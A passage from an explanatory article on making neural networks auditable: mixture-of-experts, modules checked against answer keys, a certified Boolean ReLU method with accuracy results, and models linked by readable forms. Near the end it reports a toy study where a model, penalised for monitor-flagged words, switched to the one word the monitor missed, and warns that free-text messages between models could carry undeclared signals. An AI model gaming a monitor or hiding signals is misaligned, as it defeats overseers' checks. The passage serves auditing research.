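Each expert has its own weights but not a closed interface, because its output is added to the transformer's running total. A change to one expert can therefore change which experts later layers select. An auditor also cannot check an expert with every possible set of partners, since there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 128 in a single layer. Dividing a standard mixture model into experts does not reduce its performance, but checking those experts separately saves an auditor little work.

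### Parts with an answer key

Some designers give each part a question with a known correct answer. Zakershahrak (2025), in *Interpretable by Design*, trained a network to move through small grid worlds and gave it separate output modules for different questions, such as which squares it could reach in a given number of moves. A program can calculate the right answers, so an auditor can check each of these modules against them.

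Training on both questions and movement reduced the network's average return from 0.89 to 0.82 and raised its overlap with the correct set of reachable squares from 0.72 to 0.97. Training on questions alone raised the overlap to 0.99 but gave a return of only 0.31. A network can therefore answer questions about its world correctly without using that knowledge to choose its moves. An auditor who checked only the answers would learn little about its behaviour.

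Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, go further and specify what the smallest parts compute. Their method learns a rule whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1:

1. For each input bit, it estimates how often flipping that bit changes the correct answer, using pairs of training examples that differ only there.
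2. It takes the most influential bits, between 4 and 10 in the experiments, and tabulates the most common answer for each combination of their values. A standard program turns the table into a compact formula of ANDs and ORs.
3. It learns a second formula that predicts where the first is wrong, and joins the two with XOR, which flips the answer wherever the second formula outputs 1.
4. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds, then translates the combined formula into a network of ReLU units.

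The researchers prove that the translation is exact, meaning that the finished network agrees with the formula on every possible input of 0s and 1s. For example, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes AND for two bits a and b, because it is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

This proof does not show that the formula is the right one. A separate theorem limits the formula's error if the method finds the influential bits correctly and the mistakes left after each round depend on only a few bits. The exact agreement also holds only for inputs of 0 and 1. If both inputs to the AND unit were 0.9, it would output 0.8, which has no logical meaning. Further training could also break the agreement.

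Ghoukasian and Kratsios tested the method on random rules with 12 to 23 input bits, and compared it with ordinary ReLU networks of the same depth and layer widths. These are four of their 11 settings:

| Input bits | Training examples | Accuracy of exact network | Accuracy of ordinary network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1,000 | 84% | 92% |
| 15 | 1,000 | 99% | 73% |
| 20 | All 1,048,576 possible inputs | 92% | 100% |
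| 23 | 4,000 | 61% | 93% |

The ordinary network was more accurate in seven of the 11 settings. The exact network did best in the second row, where the rule depended on eight bits and each round could use eight.

The gates do well on most of the five tests. An auditor can locate each one, knows what it should output, and can be sure that nothing bypasses it as long as the inputs are bits. The larger parts are less clear. The second formula corrects the first, so nobody can state its job without describing the first. On the eight-pixel retina, a version limited to four bits per round would start with the four pixels that most affect the final answer. These could come from both sides of the image, so the parts might not match the two detectors. The auditor can at least study the formula instead of the network, though 20 formulas joined by XOR may still be hard to understand.

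### Separate models that exchange messages

A developer can also leave each network whole and connect several networks through messages that people can read. Suppose one model reads a doctor's letter and fills in a form, and a second model recommends a treatment using only the form. If the form has five fields with four options each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible forms. An auditor can run the second model on all of them and have doctors judge its recommendations. If the model always gives the same answer to the same form, this test covers every recommendation it can make, even though nobody understands how it works inside.

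The first model is harder to check because nobody can list every possible letter, so the auditor has to test a sample and estimate an error rate. But both models are easy to locate, and each has a job that people can state. They share no activations, so the form is their only connection unless the surrounding software also gives them shared memory or files.

Much of this advantage disappears if the first model writes free text instead, because there are far too many possible messages to test and the choice of words can carry undeclared information. In one of Ward and colleagues' toy tasks, a small model earned extra reward for using words such as "actually" and "indeed", and a monitor flagged all of these words except "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently. "A banana is indeed yellow" has the same plain meaning as "A banana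 is yellow", but earned a higher reward. If developers train two models together, rewards could shape their messages in a similar way.

A restrictive form reduces performance. If the letter mentions an allergy and the form has no field for it, the second model never receives that information. Developers also have to train and run several models, and the auditor has to examine each one as well as the complete system.

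For systems that use free text, an auditor can test whether the wording matters. The auditor extracts the facts a message is supposed to convey, rewrites them in a standard form and gives that version to the second model. If the second model's recommendation changes, the original message contained something that the standard version left out. That could be a legitimate detail, such as the allergy, or an undeclared signal.
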